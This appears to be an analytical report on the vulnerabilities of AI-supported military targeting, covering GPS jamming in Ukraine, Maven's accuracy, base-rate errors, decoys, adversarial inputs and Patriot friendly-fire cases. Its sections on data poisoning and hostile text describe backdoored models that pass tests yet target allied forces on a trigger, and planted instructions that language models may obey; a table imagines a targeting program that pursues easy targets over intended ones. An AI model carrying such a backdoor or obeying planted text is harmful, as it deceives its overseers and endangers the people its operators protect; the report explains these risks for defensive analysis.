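| JDAM, a guidance kit for aircraft bombs | Hit rates dropped within weeks of its introduction in February 2023, and bombs missed by between 20 metres and 1.2 km. An improved version arrived in May, but Russia adapted again and hit rates reached a low in July |
| Guided rockets fired from HIMARS launchers | Could miss by 15 metres or more under jamming |
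| GBU-39, a small bomb dropped from aircraft | Nearly 90 percent hit their targets |
| Storm Shadow, a British cruise missile | Less affected, because it has two other navigation systems besides GPS |

Jamming was probably the main cause, since several GPS-guided weapons became less accurate as Russia adapted its defences, and a more jam-resistant JDAM regained accuracy for a time. There may have been other causes, because some shells guided by other methods also became less effective, and Ukrainian assessors could not establish why. Kyiv Post suggests that crews may have skipped steps when programming Excalibur or received inaccurate coordinates from drones.

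The JDAM figures also show that a misled weapon can miss by more than one that has lost its signal. The US Air Force says a JDAM without GPS, guided by its onboard motion sensors, should usually land within 30 metres of its target if the aircraft gives it accurate starting data. Misses of a kilometre suggest some bombs were following false signals or had started with bad data.

Ukraine's gunners responded to the jamming by going back to ordinary shells, which they had never stopped using. Its commanders asked for older, unguided cluster rockets, which jamming cannot affect, and sent drones to destroy known jammers before firing HIMARS. The loss was still serious, and The Washington Post calls the jamming a key reason why Russia regained the initiative, but Ukraine could still use its artillery. The case strongly supports the claims that new weapons bring real advantages and that opponents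 can reach the weapons' weak points. It also shows that older methods need not decay, at least in an army that uses them every day.

### Moving the guidance on board

Radio links gave small drones a similar weakness. The Hoover Institution estimates that Ukraine loses up to 5,000 small drones a month to electromagnetic attack. One response is to have AI guide the drone in the final stage of flight, which replaces dependence on a radio signal with dependence on a vision model.

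Guidance software only partly replaces the pilot's link to the drone, since the pilot usually still needs the link to reach the area and mark a target. Suppose the link lasts until the pilot marks a target on 80 percent of flights, but all the way to the target on only 30 percent. Pilots steering by hand could then hit at most 30 percent of the time. If the software takes over once the target is marked and follows it to impact 70 percent of the time, 56 percent of flights end in a hit. But if smoke, darkness or camouflage halves the software's success rate to 35 percent, only 28 percent of flights do, slightly below the maximum for steering by hand under the same jamming.

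A drone's radio link and its vision software also fail in different ways. A jammer has to transmit from within range, so the other side can locate and destroy it, but a net that hides a truck from the software gives off no signal. A jammer affects the drones near it, whereas a flaw in a vision model affects every drone that runs that model. A pilot can see the picture break up when the link fails, but nobody may be watching if the software then drifts onto the wrong vehicle.

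This trade-off is probably still worthwhile where jamming is as heavy as it is in Ukraine. How long that lasts depends on how quickly Russia learns to defeat the vision models. Patt says that a new weapon in this war is most effective for only about two weeks before countermeasures emerge, and that a radio needs reprogramming or replacing after about three months.

### Chinese writing on attacking systems

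Chinese military writers treat the connections within an enemy's force as a main target. Jeffrey Engstrom's 2018 RAND study of their work describes a theory in which war is a contest between systems of sensors, command posts, weapons and communications. The aim of "system destruction warfare" is to stop the enemy's system from functioning as a whole, which may not require destroying most of its forces. According to Engstrom, Chinese planners want to disrupt the flow of information, essential functions such as command and reconnaissance, the structure that connects them, and the timing of operations.

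An AI-supported kill chain gives an attacker targets of all these kinds. Timing may be the easiest to overlook. If an attacker delays drone video by half an hour, a mobile launcher may have moved by the time a strike arrives, even though the targeting software is undamaged.

*The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military text quoted by CNAS, gives networks similar importance, saying that "victory in war first starts from victory in cyberspace". A senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that Russia was certainly sharing with China what it had learned about Western weapons, and that China was watching the war anyway.

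These texts are good evidence of what Chinese planners would try to do, but they do not show that China could do it against American forces. China faces the same problem. In 2016, CNAS listed China among the countries moving towards digital dependence, so an American attack on its networks could become more damaging as its forces modernise.

### The first-strike argument

According to CNAS, dependence gives both sides in a crisis a reason to attack first. The weaker state expects to lose unless it cripples the stronger state's networks at the start. The stronger state knows it cannot fight well without those networks, so it is tempted to destroy the weaker state's means of attack before they can be used. The historical example is Japan in 1941. Its navy ran on oil, and the threat that an American embargo would immobilize it was a major factor in the decision to attack Pearl Harbor.

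The example fits imperfectly because Japan knew that its supply was under threat and roughly what would happen if it waited. A state that depends on AI may not know whether an enemy has found a way to disable the AI, and that uncertainty could make its leaders cautious instead.

Schneider's later research found evidence of such caution. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a war game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equal rival. The researchers told some teams that they could hack the rival's nuclear command system, some that their own was open to attack, some both, and some neither.

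In the more intense of the two crises, 21 percent of the teams that had only the ability to hack used nuclear weapons, as did 11 percent of those with both the ability and the vulnerability. No other team did. Teams with only the vulnerability were also the least likely to put their nuclear forces on alert, and many of their players said the vulnerability had made them more restrained. One player said the team had held back because its command system "might be compromised".

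This counts against the idea that a vulnerable state will rush to strike, but supports the idea that an attacker will want to exploit a weak point. Among teams that could hack the rival, 82 percent of those whose own system was safe did so, compared with 92 percent of those whose system was vulnerable. Some in the second group said they had attacked because they assumed their own system was already compromised. Vulnerability may therefore encourage a first move in cyberspace even when it discourages the use of nuclear weapons.

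Some teams of players also responded to vulnerability by letting lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons, or by planning to automate the launch, so that an attack on their communications could not prevent retaliation. This made their deterrent harder to disable but an accidental launch more likely. A force worried about jamming could make the same tradeoff by giving its conventional weapons more autonomy.

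The game is a limited test of the paradox. Its two states were equals, so it could not show how a weak state would behave towards a strong one. Fear of nuclear war may also have restrained players who would have acted sooner with conventional weapons.

Historical research also gives the first-strike argument little support. James Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) finds that war appears to have been less frequent in periods when attackers had the greater advantage. This is evidence against a simple link between offensive advantage and war, but Fearon measures that advantage by how long and decisive wars were, not by how exposed one side was to a surprise attack. Caitlin Talmadge's study of the Cold War, as Grauer summarises it, concludes that new technologies seldom caused escalation by themselves but could speed up escalation that had political or military causes.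 Michael Horowitz, in the same collection, argues that the speed of autonomous weapons could tempt a state to strike first, while doubts about their reliability could hold it back.

Others expect some technologies to make war less likely. *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (Kroenig, 2021) argues that new technology in American and allied forces will probably reinforce stability, and *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?* (Nelson, 2025) argues that some uses could strengthen defences. Dangerous cases are still possible, but these arguments make it hard to defend a general rule that dependence leads to war.

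A state that has decided to fight has good reason to open the war by attacking the systems its opponent depends on. This makes the first hours of a war more dangerous for a force that depends on AI, even if that dependence did nothing to cause the war.

### What AI changes

Much of the dependence on AI continues an older dependence on digital technology. A targeting program needs electricity, communications and data centres, and an enemy can attack these much as it could 20 years ago. AI can even reduce some older weaknesses. It can steer a drone without a radio link, and *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* notes that machine learning can help maintain a picture of events when some sensors fail.

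The larger change is that AI can take over judgements that people used to make. GPS provides a weapon's position, but a vision model can identify objects for an analyst. A force that loses GPS needs another way to navigate. If the vision model fails, the force needs people who can identify the objects themselves, and those people take longer to replace than a GPS receiver.

AI can also fail without appearing to. According to *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, the algorithms that sort intelligence data are particularly open to manipulation, and small changes could eventually lead operators to distrust everything the system produces. Before then, they may trust it too much. Maven's users would notice at once if it went offline and could turn to whatever fallback they had, but if it mislabelled vehicles, they might go on approving targets at full speed. In the model's terms, F would then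 depend on how long the error went unnoticed, and even a force with an excellent fallback would have no reason to use it until someone caught the error.

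## Errors in unfamiliar conditions and under deliberate deception

A vision model can mislabel a vehicle because of something as ordinary as snow, or because an opponent has deliberately fooled it. On an analyst's screen, both errors appear as a labeled box, just like a correct detection.

### How a recognition model learns

Developers train an image-recognition model on thousands of images in which people have marked and named the objects. The model converts the pixels of each image into a score for every label on its list. A training program compares the scores with the correct label and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model so that this label scores higher. It repeats this until the model gets most of the images right. One Maven algorithm might need 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the programme.

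The model learns from its training images which features to use, without anyone specifying them. If every tank in those images stands on yellow ground, the model may rely on the colour of the ground almost as much as on the turret. Training doesn't correct this because the shortcut works on every training image, but the shortcut fails when a tank stands in front of jungle.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to train and test a model and the data the model receives in use. Even a small change can degrade a model. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, lists dirt on a sensor, an update to the sensor's software and a slowly changing landscape as examples.

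The model gives no warning because of the way it produces its scores. Many classifiers turn raw scores into percentages like this:

percentage for one label = e^(its raw score) ÷ sum of e^(raw score) over all labels

Suppose a model has only three labels and gives an object a raw score of 4 for "tank", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "building". The formula turns this into 94 percent for "tank". The percentages always add up to 100 across the three labels, so even a combine harvester gets one of them. If its bulk and long unloading pipe produce the same raw scores, the screen will show a tank at 94 percent. That number measures how far "tank" outscored the other two labels, not the chance that the object is a tank.

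Developers can add an "unknown" label or ignore low scores, but these measures only partly solve the problem. The National Academies found that AI models cannot robustly detect when data fall outside what they were trained on. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) contrast this with mechanical systems, which typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways.

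### Maven outside the desert

Maven's developers trained its early models mostly on drone video from the Middle East. Most of what the public knows about their accuracy elsewhere comes from Manson, whom The Wire China interviewed and whose book Kraus (2026) reviewed in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* also gives an early figure, and *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises test results that Bloomberg published in 2024.

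| Where and when | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First combat trials, 2017 | About 80 percent accuracy after a week | Trajectory Magazine |
| Early operations | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70 percent success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30 percent or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, 2022, before retraining | 10 to 30 percent | The Wire China |
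| Tests reported in 2024 | About 60 percent, against 84 percent for analysts | *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |
| Ukraine, long after Maven's arrival | Ten wrong detections per square kilometre | *Point, click, destroy* |

Bloomberg also reported that Maven's accuracy dropped to 30 percent or less in snow.

The first two rows could both be true, although they seem to conflict. Suppose 100 people appear in a video, and the software draws boxes around 80 of them and around 120 bushes and rocks. It has found 80 percent of the people, but 60 percent of its boxes are wrong. Early versions made errors of this kind, labelling clouds in Somalia as flying school buses and trees in Afghanistan as people.

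Maven can also find more tanks than analysts despite its lower detection rate, because it can search far more ground. If 1,000 tanks are spread evenly over a region and the analysts have time to examine a tenth of it, they will find 84 of the 100 tanks there. Maven could examine the whole region and find 600. But at ten false alarms per square kilometre, searching 1,000 square kilometres would also produce 10,000 false alarms, which would take one person almost 28 hours to clear at ten seconds each.

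Maven's developers also struggled to establish whether the software was better or worse than people, partly because they had no baseline for human performance.

These figures are old, and no newer overall score appears to be public. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces Maven's imagery models, lists accuracy that will "meet or exceed human detection" as an objective. Manson's more recent reporting is mixed. In 2023 the US began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and it has since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. But accuracy at sea is still unsatisfactory, and on a boat with one camera a drop of spray can interrupt tracking. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that target recognition had not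 succeeded on the autonomous drones the US is developing, partly because of late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone.

### Retraining during a war

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's models could not recognise Russian tanks or pick out objects in snow. They also could not tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off, so analysts could not use them to assess damage. The Americans gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the column of tanks on the road to Kyiv. They had Microsoft, Amazon and other suppliers retrain the models, sometimes overnight, and detection scores recovered. The programme kept about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms for Ukraine.

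This is good evidence that developers can correct errors caused by distribution shift, but they did so in favourable conditions. Nobody was attacking the American data centres, and the enemy had lined up its tanks in the open. A force fighting its own war might have neither advantage. Its models would also be least accurate in the opening days, when fast targeting matters most. In 2017 Maven's first director, Jack Shanahan, stressed the need to refine the algorithm in the first five days of a deployment, because new terrain might have more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals, UAS Vision reported.

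A force can prepare by collecting and labelling data, but this is slow and unglamorous. Maven's staff found that American submarine-hunting aircraft wiped their hard drives after every mission. The project's first image labellers were volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes wrote expletives on the pictures. NGA now has a labelling contract worth about $700 million.

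### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that performs as well as it did in testing can still produce mostly false alarms when few targets are hostile. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 vehicles passing through an area are hostile, and the detector catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It gives 90 true alarms and 495 false ones (5 percent of 9,900), so only about 15 percent of its alarms are right.

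The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = d × h ÷ (d × h + f × (1 − h))

where h is the share of vehicles that are hostile, known as the base rate, d is the share of hostile vehicles the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless vehicles it wrongly flags. The result depends heavily on h:

| Hostile vehicles among 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
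|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | About 500 | 2% |

The detector is the same in all four rows. Users on a front line where half the vehicles belong to the enemy would learn to trust it, with good reason. If they then used it in a city where one vehicle in a thousand is hostile, 98 percent of its alarms would be false.

Improving the detector enough to compensate would be very hard. With 100 hostile vehicles, the rate of wrong flags would have to drop from 5 percent to 0.9 percent for half the alarms to be right. With ten, it would have to drop to 0.09 percent. Distribution shift usually raises that rate. If the detector caught only half of ten hostile vehicles in the city and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the others, it would give five true alarms and 999 false ones.

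One argument for accepting less accurate AI at sea relies on base rates. Bateman and Manson discuss the idea that in a war over Taiwan, commercial ships would have had time to leave, so nearly every ship left in an area would be hostile. A model that could detect ships but not identify them might then be good enough. The reasoning is sound if only hostile ships remain. But a fishing boat that could not leave would be in great danger, as would the attacker's own ships unless the weapons had a separate way to recognise them.

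A second source of evidence can help a great deal. If another sensor with the same error rates checked the 585 alarms in the original example, and its mistakes were independent of the detector's, it would confirm 81 of the true alarms and about 25 of the false ones. True alarms would make up 77 percent of those confirmed, compared with 15 percent of the original 585. A second model looking at the same picture would help much less, because it might well make the same mistakes. Frank Whitworth, then head of NGA, told Defense One (2025) that distinguishing combatants from non-combatants required several "layers" of data.

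The example also assumes that a camera can detect hostility. Maven correctly detected a car near Barisha in 2019, but that did not establish who was in it. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that in Gaza, inaccurate AI-generated intelligence about the identity and location of militants contributed to Israeli strikes that killed scores of civilians, and that facial recognition errors contributed to wrongful arrests. When a force searches a whole population for a small number of militants, even a low error rate can implicate many innocent people.

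### Decoys and camouflage

An opponent can also cause errors on purpose. The main methods differ in what they require:

| Method | What the opponent needs | Publicly known use outside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys and camouflage | A rough idea of what the sensors detect | Routine in war for generations |
| Adversarial inputs | The model, a close copy, or many chances to test it | None known in battle |
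| Data poisoning | Access to the training data, or control over what it shows | None known in a military system |
| Hostile text | A way to put text where a language model will read it | Shown against commercial assistants, but none known in a military system |

Armies used decoys long before AI. In 1944, the US Army fielded a unit with inflatable tanks in France to mislead German observers. A decoy has to look like a tank to fool a person, but to fool a model it only needs the features that the model associates with tanks. Maven's models could not distinguish wrecked tanks from working ones in Ukraine, so every wreck left in a field could act as a decoy, at no cost and without anyone intending it.

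Decoys and camouflage both reduce the share of alarms that are right. Suppose the defender adds 300 decoys to the original example, and the detector flags 90 percent of them. The 270 extra false alarms lower the share that are right from 15 to about 11 percent. If camouflage also halves the detection rate for the real vehicles, the share falls to less than 6 percent. The defender has spent little, but the attacker must check many more alarms or risk wasting munitions.

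Combining sensors makes an AI weapon harder to fool with decoys, because a decoy that fools a camera may give off no heat or have the wrong radar return. But a defender can still watch which decoys draw fire and build more of those, without knowing how the model works.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an object or signal that an opponent designs to make a model err, using details that affect the model but would not mislead a person. An image model adds up small contributions from thousands of pixels. Changes that are each hardly visible can all push the total in the same direction until the model outputs a different label.

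In an experiment cited by the National Academies, researchers made small alterations to stop signs that led a classifier to label them as speed limit signs, although a driver would still have recognized them as stop signs. The experiment showed that such attacks can work on physical objects as well as digital images, but a road sign is an easy case because it is flat and cameras usually view it from the front. Alterations to a tank would have to work from many angles and distances, in changing light, and perhaps in infrared.

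The attacker also needs to know a good deal about the model, and the most direct way to learn this is to obtain a copy. An attacker without a copy can still learn about the model's training data and weaknesses by feeding it many inputs and observing the answers, which the National Academies note can work even with limited access. An enemy is more likely to get hold of a model inside a weapon than one on a guarded server. According to Manson, the CIA smuggled early versions of an explosive-laden autonomous jet ski into Ukraine, and one later washed up in Turkey. Its software has not been publicly identified, but the incident shows that a force can lose control of such equipment.

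No public evidence shows that anyone has used an adversarial input successfully in battle. Secrecy could explain this, but so could the existence of simpler methods. Toh and Ayoub report that relatively basic jamming easily foiled the autonomous drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine, so Russia had little reason to study their vision models. The National Academies likewise judge that ordinary cyberattacks on networks and software often matter more than the newer attacks on AI. Adversarial inputs could become more useful to attackers as drones rely less on radio links and jamming becomes less effective.

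### Data poisoning

Data poisoning is the corruption of a model's training data so that it learns a hidden fault. A crude attack makes the model worse at everything, which ordinary testing should reveal. A backdoor is more dangerous because the model behaves normally until it encounters the attacker's chosen trigger, such as a particular pattern, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. The attacker can plant a backdoor without changing any labels, so someone checking that every tank is labeled "tank" would find nothing wrong. Testers also cannot try every possible trigger.

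An attacker might reach the training data through a supplier, a public dataset or the people who label images. Retraining creates another opportunity, because it brings in new data after the original checks. A force that has to retrain overnight, as in the Ukrainian case, has little time to examine the new data.

The National Academies warn that camouflage and deception can also corrupt training data, so an opponent may not need to break into a computer system to do it. One American defence official told Manson that the US watches the Chinese military "all the time" to get training data. China therefore controls some of the data used to train the models, and could keep some equipment or markings out of sight until a war.

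The training data for small military vision models is easier to check than the data for large language models. Two dozen algorithms trained on 10,000 images each would use 240,000 images. At 30 seconds an image, one person could review them in about 2,000 hours, or a working year. That would catch obvious tampering, though not necessarily a well-hidden trigger. Nobody could read everything used to train a large language model. Toh and Ayoub add that companies train large language models outside the military's cybersecurity systems, so the Pentagon cannot protect the process directly.

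In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how an opponent could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but targets allied forces when it encounters a trigger. They cite research suggesting that such behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including tests in which experts try to provoke it. Researchers have seen this only in experiments, so the likelihood of an attack is unknown. But a successful attack would be designed to stay hidden, so the lack of known cases is less reassuring than it would be for decoys.

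### Hostile text

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text. If a document contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it, even if the user only asked for a summary. Researchers have shown this repeatedly with commercial assistants that read web pages and emails.

An opponent can do this without breaking into the system, by getting text into something the model will read. Maven has several possible entry points. According to CSIS, one of its tools lets users upload documents for a language model to analyse, and Manson says that approved open-source feeds can also enter the system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine a targeting system that combines satellite images with intercepted messages and social media posts. An enemy could write some of those messages and posts, knowing that a model would read them.

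The text could also be false. Armies have long planted messages for the enemy to intercept, such as an order to move a unit that does not exist, and these could deceive a human analyst too. Using a model adds two new risks. The model may process thousands of messages before anyone reads one, and the enemy can address it directly in words a person would find absurd.

The damage an enemy could do by planting an instruction in a message depends on how the model's output is used. If an analyst reads the original message before acting, the instruction may only waste time. If the output goes straight into a list of possible targets, the analyst may see a reasonable-looking entry and never learn that an enemy wrote part of it.

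### Fabricated answers

Language models can also produce false statements when nobody is trying to deceive them. A model generates text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or part of a word, so it can produce a precise range for a missile even if the figure appears in no document. The sentence will be as fluent as one with a documented figure. Researchers call plausible but false output a hallucination.

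A language model may also repeat a vision model's mistakes. CSIS describes a demonstration in which another company's AI system detected objects, Maven took in the detections, and users could then ask a language model about them. If the detection system had mistaken a bus for a missile launcher, the language model could have repeated that mistake even in an accurate summary of the detections. It could also have added an error of its own by fabricating a detail.

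How likely a fabrication is, and how easily someone could catch it, depends on the task:

| Task | Possible error | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a fact from a supplied document | Coordinates with one wrong digit | Compare with the document |
| Summarise several reports | "Possible" movement becomes "confirmed" | Reread the reports |
| Answer without a document | An invented range for a weapon | Consult an independent reference |
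| Explain what an enemy intends | A convincing motive with no evidence | Gather more intelligence, if there is time |

The Pentagon does not appear to have published Maven's error rates for any of these tasks. Public test scores for the same models would be a poor substitute, because a model that copies coordinates almost perfectly may still misjudge an enemy's intentions.

Even a very low error rate can matter when a staff handles many targets. Suppose a summary contains 20 factual statements, each with a 99 percent chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the whole summary has an 82 percent chance of being right (0.99 to the power of 20). A headquarters with 1,000 summaries a day would have about 180 with at least one mistake. If each statement had a 99.9 percent chance of being right, that number would fall to about 20, but the staff still wouldn't know which 20, and they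 might check less carefully because mistakes had become rare.

Developers can make a model check its own answer or compare it with the source documents. In an interview by Burnett and Kelly (2026), Manson reported a claim that such methods can control the capacity for error "rather well", but thought this needed continual testing. Comparing the answer with the source documents is more useful than having the same model check it again, because the model may repeat its first mistake.

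### Comparison with human error

Supporters of military AI reply that people make mistakes too. One leading member of the Maven team told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human", and supporters have good examples. Just before one American drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. Maven later detected the shepherd in the same video in less than a second. During a raid in Maven's early days, an algorithm picked out someone hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. In 2021, an American strike in Kabul, carried out without Maven, killed ten civilians. Another member of the Maven team later argued that they would have lived if the military had put AI on its drones sooner.

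The shepherd is a strong example of AI's speed, but it doesn't show how many false alarms the software raised. Software that drew a box around every rock and bush would also have found the shepherd in under a second, but it would have been unusable. The Kabul case is harder to judge. AI might well have noticed people whom the operators overlooked. But the Americans had also wrongly linked an aid worker's car to Islamic State, and a model that correctly labelled it as a car would not have fixed that mistake.

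A machine can perform worse than a person. Maven did worse than analysts in the tests reported in 2024, and much worse in snow. Newer models make fewer errors, and those results should not count against them. But a force needs more than a lower average error rate on familiar images. It also needs to know how the model performs where the war is fought, against an enemy who is trying to change what the cameras see.

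People and models often make different mistakes, which is the best reason to use both. In the 2024 figures, analysts missed 16 percent of objects and Maven missed about 40 percent. If those misses were independent, together they would miss only about 6 percent. They could come close to that only if the analysts searched the images before seeing the objects Maven had marked, and if the snow or camouflage that hid a tank from Maven did not also hide it from the analysts.

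## When a model behaves against intent inside a larger system

A vision model, a radar and an operator can each do what their designers and commanders asked and still, together, attack something nobody wanted to attack. In the strict sense, a system behaves against intent when every part meets its specification, the written description of what it must do, but the whole does something its users did not want. Testing each part separately will miss this because no part is faulty. In most real accidents a part has also failed, but the failure does far more damage when the rest of the system relies on a wrong assumption about that part.

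There are four main sources of such behaviour:

| Source | What goes wrong | Invented example from AI targeting |
|---|---|---|
| A goal stated wrongly | The system pursues what its developers measured, which differs from what they wanted | Developers train a program to propose targets that commanders approve, so it favours easy targets over important ones |
| Use outside the design conditions | A design that was sound for one job does another | A headquarters uses a tool built for planning over several days to approve strikes within minutes |
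| Mismatched assumptions between parts | One part's output means something different to the next part | A vision model reports where a truck was in its last image, and the artillery software treats this as where the truck is now |
| Tight coupling | One step triggers the next too fast for anyone to intervene | A gun crew receives an approved target and fires before a correction arrives |

For a learned model, use outside the design conditions means distribution shift. A system whose calculations are simple and fully understood can also be used outside its design conditions, as the American Patriot air defence system was in 1991. In 2003, Patriot batteries also shot down two allied aircraft. These cases have an unusually full public record, but they involved conventional software, not machine learning.

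### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 people and wounded 97, and the defenders fired no Patriot missiles as it came down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the computer in a battery guarding the air base converted time.

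When Patriot's radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be when the radar next looked. The system then examined only the range gate, a small area around that point. If the object appeared inside the gate, the system treated it as a Scud and tracked it.

Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To use the count in a prediction, the computer had to convert it, and its registers held only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the conversion lost a tiny amount. GAO's figures imply a loss of about a ten-millionth of a second per tick. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million ticks, so the total error was

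3,600,000 × 0.00000009536 s ≈ 0.3433 s

The range gate moved by the missile's speed multiplied by this error:

2,000 m/s × 0.3433 s ≈ 687 m

The table gives GAO's figures for increasing running times. The last column follows from an Israeli measurement of a 20 percent shift after eight hours.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate's width |
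|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

At 50 percent the Scud falls outside the gate. The battery had been running for over 100 hours, so its computer was looking in the wrong place, found nothing there and did not track the missile. (GAO's distances imply a Scud speed of 2,000 metres a second. Its text gives 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the shift after 100 hours about 575 metres, still far too much.)

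The clock had been accurate enough for Patriot's original job. The system's designers expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour, and to run for only a few hours before moving. After four hours, the error against such a target would have been about nine metres. In the Gulf, the Army put Patriots in permanent positions and used them against missiles two and a half times as fast. Both changes increased the error, and nobody had recalculated it for the new job.

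The Army's Patriot office received the Israeli data on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. A shift of 20 percent after eight hours means a shift of 50 percent after 20 hours, but GAO found that officials never made this calculation because they assumed that other users were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

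Switching the system off and on would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. Crews could have done this every few hours, but no one told them to. American commanders had also decided against attaching external data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down without warning. The Army learned of the problem only because the Israelis did attach them.

The rounding error removed whatever chance the Patriot battery had of stopping the Scud that killed 28 people. A working range gate would have let the battery fire, but how often Patriots stopped Scuds in that war is still disputed, so it is too strong to say that the error killed them.

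### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, two days into the Iraq war, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both people aboard. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, and the crew believed it was coming straight at them.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors. Most of them involve an assumption that was reasonable from where one group of people stood:

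| Part of the system | What people assumed | What was true that night |
|---|---|---|
| Classification rules | The computer should recognise every anti-radiation missile in the world | The rules were so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them |
| Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder | It was working, because it had passed a ground check | It had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit display did not show |
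| Patriot's friend-or-foe equipment | It would recognise friendly aircraft | It sent the encrypted query, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted one |
| Battery's communications | Headquarters would share its wider picture of the air | The equipment was still in transit from the US, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
| Landing procedures | Aircraft that kept to the published speeds and heights would be safe | The procedures did not take account of where the Patriots were |
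| Crew training | Crews should react fast and trust the system | Waiting would probably have led the computer to reclassify the aircraft as its path changed |

The crew had about a minute to decide. The sequence from classification to destruction took three minutes, according to The Cove. A person fired the missile, and when British investigators say that the battery was operating "autonomously", they mean that it was cut off from its headquarters.

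In the friend-or-foe system, a ground station sends a coded radio query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. A missing reply can mean that the aircraft is hostile, that the transponder has failed or that the codes do not match, but Patriot's software counted it as one sign of a hostile missile. The Tornado's crew could not use the procedure for aircraft with failed transponders because they did not know that theirs had failed.

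The missing codes may have been less useful as a backup than is often assumed. If a power failure had disabled the whole transponder, it would not have replied to the unencrypted query either.

US Central Command blamed the transponder, Aerospace Daily & Defense Report noted at the time, but the British defence minister told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" (Hansard, 2004). British investigators agreed that a reply from the transponder would have prevented the attack, but narrower classification rules, a better data link or a short delay would probably have prevented it too. Blaming only the transponder would lead the Air Force to repair aircraft but would leave the Army's rules unchanged.

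Two accounts of the crew's experience also differ, though both could be true. FlightGlobal describes the crew as newly trained, while the Ministry of Defence says they were fully trained but had practised on generic threats, with little training on Iraqi ones or false alarms.

The US Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days among as many as 60 Patriot units, which engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If every unit had observed every flight, there would have been almost 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. Patriot made a fatal mistake in two of them, fewer than one in a million. But Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, counts those two among only 11 engagements, so nearly one in five was against a friendly aircraft. Firing whenever the system reported a threat was therefore dangerous,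 even though it seems very reliable when judged by all its chances for error.

Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former head of operational testing, questioned why Patriots were firing at aircraft at all, since the coalition controlled the sky. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, he argued that a system unable to tell an aircraft from a missile needed much stricter rules for firing. His argument is strong because stricter rules would have made the system safer without improving its classifier.

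### The F/A-18

The second shootdown followed from an attempt to prevent a repeat of the first. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by leaving the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby. The system could still track missiles but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready", which gave the commanders time for a second look.

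Later, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare for a possible engagement, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher became ready, the system fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile but found a US Navy F/A-18 fighter instead, and the interceptor destroyed it, killing the pilot.

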